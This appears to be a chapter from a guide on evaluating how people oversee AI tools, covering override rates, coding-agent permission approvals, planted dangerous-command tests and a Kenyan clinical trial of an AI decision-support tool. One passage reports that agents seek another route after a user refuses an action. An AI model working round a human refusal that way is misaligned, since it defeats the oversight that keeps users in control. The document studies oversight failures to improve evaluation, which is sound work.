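In an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, customer-service staff could send an AI assistant's suggested reply unchanged or edit it first. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that they sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Unedited use rose steadily during the experiment, while editing stayed about level. The staff may have learned which suggestions were good, or stopped reading them carefully.

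Overriding can also become more common over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts that use a patient's genes to warn about certain painkillers, and found that clinicians became more likely to override with each additional alert. That may have been sensible, because some alerts concerned repeat prescriptions for patients who had already tolerated the drug. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a more dangerous process, in which false alerts make overriding a habit and clinicians then miss the true ones.

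Opinions don't move in a consistent direction either, so an organisation has to measure those of its own staff. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), staff at a state transportation department rated Microsoft's Copilot less useful after an eight-week pilot than they had expected, though their trust hardly changed. In another Copilot study, *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), scientific staff's ratings rose markedly over time, while administrators' started high and rose only a little.

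One way to detect a change is to model each person's agreement with the tool over time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, does this for people reading medical cases:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × session number

Here p is the probability that a reader agrees with the AI, a is that reader's starting level, and b is the change per session across all readers. If a reader agrees 70 percent of the time at first and b is 0.05, agreement will reach 86 percent after 20 sessions. The model counts agreement with right and wrong outputs alike, so a large b is a reason to run another planted-error test.

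Long use of an AI tool may also weaken the skills people need to catch errors. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall. The review also describes an experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'. The juniors showed no average gain on a later task without AI.

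### People who supervise AI agents

Programmers have the most experience of supervising AI agents. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, reads files, edits code and runs commands, and its users can approve each action or let actions go ahead automatically. Early in 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives these figures:

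| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Work steps that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic infers that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users are also the ones who kept using the product, and more cautious people may have stopped. Also, not every interruption means the user caught an error. Users stepped in to supply missing context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent.

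People correct agents more often after the work than during it. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted a steady 3.5 to 5.2 percent of the time but pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts. They pushed back about equally often whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent. But a scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines when the agent wrote everything, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared. Frequent pushback is therefore poor evidence that users are catching the errors that matter.

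*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which would be reasonable if nearly all the actions were safe. To test whether people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, although the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked through requests fastest.

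An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the figure to 89.6 percent. Anthropic sells the product and designed the test, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The announcement does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, so we know its H but not its F. The poor result for human reviewers is still hard to dismiss, because the commands were meant to be obvious.

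Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 percent, which was not significantly different. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Seventy percent of developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't. This gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

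Frequent approval doesn't necessarily mean trust. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests because of habit, fatigue or deadlines.

### Why a long series of actions is harder to check

A loan officer can compare one recommendation with one file. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each instruction to Claude Code set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Small risks add up over a series like that. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a task takes 100 actions. The chance that the task includes at least one harmful action is

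1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5 percent

If a person checks every action but catches only 14 percent of the harmful ones, the chance that one gets through is still 8.2 percent. Catching 89 percent would cut that chance to 1.1 percent. Someone who wrongly blocks 3 percent of safe actions will also interrupt each task about three times, which is a strong incentive to stop checking.

The actions also depend on one another. If an agent misunderstands the task at step 3, steps 4 to 100 may all look reasonable to someone checking them one at a time. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the result may not reveal the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, so refusing an action may not stop the agent either.

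An evaluator should therefore plant errors early and late in a series of actions, including an error made up of steps that each look harmless but together go beyond what the user asked for. The evaluator should report how many actions the agent took before the user noticed and whether the damage could still be undone. It is also worth testing how well people review the agent's plan, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans. Somebody also has to keep records of the agent's actions, which only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues did.

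Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make oversight difficult and that long use weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They want developers and employers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capability. The test results support the first claim, but a drop within one session could be due to boredom and isn't evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

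### When to check again

For a tool like the bank's, a reasonable schedule might be:

| How often | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every week | Logs of overrides, disputes and time per decision, by kind of output, branch and shift |
| Every three months | A random sample of followed and overridden outputs, which experts judge without knowing what the tool or staff decided |
| Every six months | A planted-error test with new cases, and some cases without the tool |
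| Every year | Observation, separate interviews with each rank, and updates to the map of authority and the cost table |

The intervals are a matter of judgement, and a tool that can kill someone needs shorter ones. Some events should trigger a check immediately:

- a new model, a new alert threshold or a new default setting;
- a new quota, bonus or rule about overrides;
- a new manager, or the replacement of a quarter of the staff since the last test;
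- a new kind of customer or patient;
- a serious mistake or a near miss;
- an unexplained change in the logs.

Even a change to a default setting can alter who approves what. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. If a company had measured its programmers' approval habits in July, its figures might by September have described a task that few of them still did. The organisation's contract should require the vendor to announce such changes in advance, so that the organisation can repeat the planted-error test before everyone gets the update.

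If a branch normally overrides 30 of 300 scores a month, the number will vary between about 20 and 40 by chance alone, so a small change in the logs may not mean anything. Repeat tests are also imprecise. If officers catch about half of 200 planted errors in each round, the test could easily miss a fall of less than 14 percentage points in the share they catch.

### When a measure stops measuring

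Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, turned a measure much like an override rate into a target. Its tool, AI Consult, reads clinicians' notes during a visit and shows green, yellow or red. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can keep their decision. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that managers tracked the share of visits "left in red", those where the tool's last output on some part of the visit was still red.

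At first this share was 35 to 40 percent, about the same as in the comparison group, colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly. Managers then coached clinicians and told them their own rates and how they ranked among peers. The share fell to 20 percent but stayed at 40 percent in the comparison group.

Care seems to have improved as well. Independent doctors found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But the same doctors found no serious diagnostic error in 54 percent of the visits left in red for diagnosis. They often disagreed, so that figure is rough, but it suggests that clinicians were often right to leave an alert unresolved. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20 percent of visits in red to leaving none. An evaluator should look closely at clinicians who leave none, because they may be excellent,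 may be giving in to every alert, or may be rewording their notes until the alert disappears, without changing the treatment.

Two other measures often go wrong. Staff who must choose a reason for each override may pick whichever one clears the screen fastest, and staff may behave differently when somebody is watching. Each problem leaves signs in the data:

| Problem | What the data show | How to check |
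|---|---|---|
| The override rate has become a target | Rates bunch just inside the target, while reviewers find as many errors as before | Compare H and F before and after the target, and review the cases of people with rates near zero |
| Staff choose reasons to clear the screen | One reason dominates, often the first on the list, and people choose it within a second or two | Shuffle the list, and compare some of the reasons with the files |
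| Staff behave differently when watched | Overrides or time per case change when an observer arrives and change back afterwards | Compare the same people's logs on observed and unobserved days |

If "already discussed with the patient" accounts for 60 percent of override reasons when it is listed first and 15 percent when it is listed last, most people who chose it were probably just clearing the screen. Some may have done so because the menu left out their real reason. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. It recommends monitoring response times, reasons, later safety and differences between roles.

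A visible record of each person's choices can also change behaviour, as it did in Almog's experiment with freelancers. If monitoring is permanent, the bank can't compare observed days with unobserved ones, but it could compare branches where managers see individual figures with branches where they see only totals.

### Questions for judging someone else's evaluation

Most people who rely on an evaluation didn't carry it out. A buyer, regulator or union representative can put these questions to whoever did:

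| Question | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone observe the work? | "We watched ordinary shifts, including nights, and compared what we saw with the logs." | "The vendor showed us how people use it." |
| Did you hear from every rank? | "We separately interviewed the people who receive outputs, those who can overrule them and those who set targets." | "Department heads spoke for their staff." |
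| Did the cases include wrong outputs? | "Yes. We know how many, and they include ones that staff followed." | "The tool is 95 percent accurate, so it hardly came up." |
| Did you count both kinds of error? | "We report wrong outputs followed and right outputs overridden, for each kind of output." | "Staff accepted 90 percent of recommendations." |
| Who paid, and who could change the report? | "An independent funder paid. The vendor could correct facts but nothing else." | "The vendor paid and approved the final text." |
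| Who could act on the findings? | "The head of lending, who agreed beforehand what result would stop the rollout." | "We sent the report to a committee." |
| Does it describe the tool as people use it now? | "We tested this version, under the current targets." | "We tested it before launch." |

A bad answer does not always make an evaluation useless. An evaluation without observation can still measure how many errors people catch, though it will be hard to tell why they miss the rest. But an evaluation that included no wrong outputs provides no evidence about over-reliance.

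### The questions applied to a trial in Kenya

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a randomised trial of Penda's tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range for that estimate ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

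The trial does poorly on observation. It relied on records, phone calls to patients and expert review, and doesn't report that anyone watched consultations. During the earlier rollout, Penda's staff had shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that the tool's advice often arrived too late because the system was slow. The trial also does poorly at including the views of people at every rank. It interviewed patients and cites a separate study of clinical officers' opinions, but reports nothing from nurses, pharmacists or branch managers.

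The study has better evidence on wrong outputs, but only for red alerts. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 42 to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. That is too few to estimate H, the rate at which clinicians reject wrong outputs, precisely. If clinicians had rejected half of the 42, the true rate could be about 35 to 65 percent. The lack of similar evidence on green outputs is a more serious gap, because the tool may have missed something and the clinician had no warning. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, reviewers found diagnostic errors in 20.5 percent of visits that ended with a green output for diagnosis.

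The trial gives useful but partial evidence on both kinds of error. Clinicians fully followed 19.5 percent of the red alerts, partly followed 57.3 percent and ignored 23.2 percent. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The panel rated only 82 of the alerts neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved advice it had rated safe and appropriate. So the main problem with red alerts was probably under-reliance. This may be partly because the trial added no incentives to follow the tool.

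The trial's funding is acceptable. The Gates Foundation paid for it and had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the trial, though it had funded the earlier study and helped to analyse it. The findings reached people who could use them, including Penda's managers and Kenya's health ministry. An independent safety board could recommend changing or stopping the trial.

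The trial's timing is a weakness because it began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in mostly the same clinics. Some clinicians in the comparison group had therefore probably used the tool before. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the tool's first output was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who had the tool, apparently because they learned to avoid common mistakes. If that learning lasted, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

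In the trial, AI Consult used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A clinic chain considering AI Consult with a newer model could reasonably conclude from the trial that clinicians may ignore good advice. But before relying on the tool as a safety net, the chain should have doctors review a few hundred green outputs from the new version.
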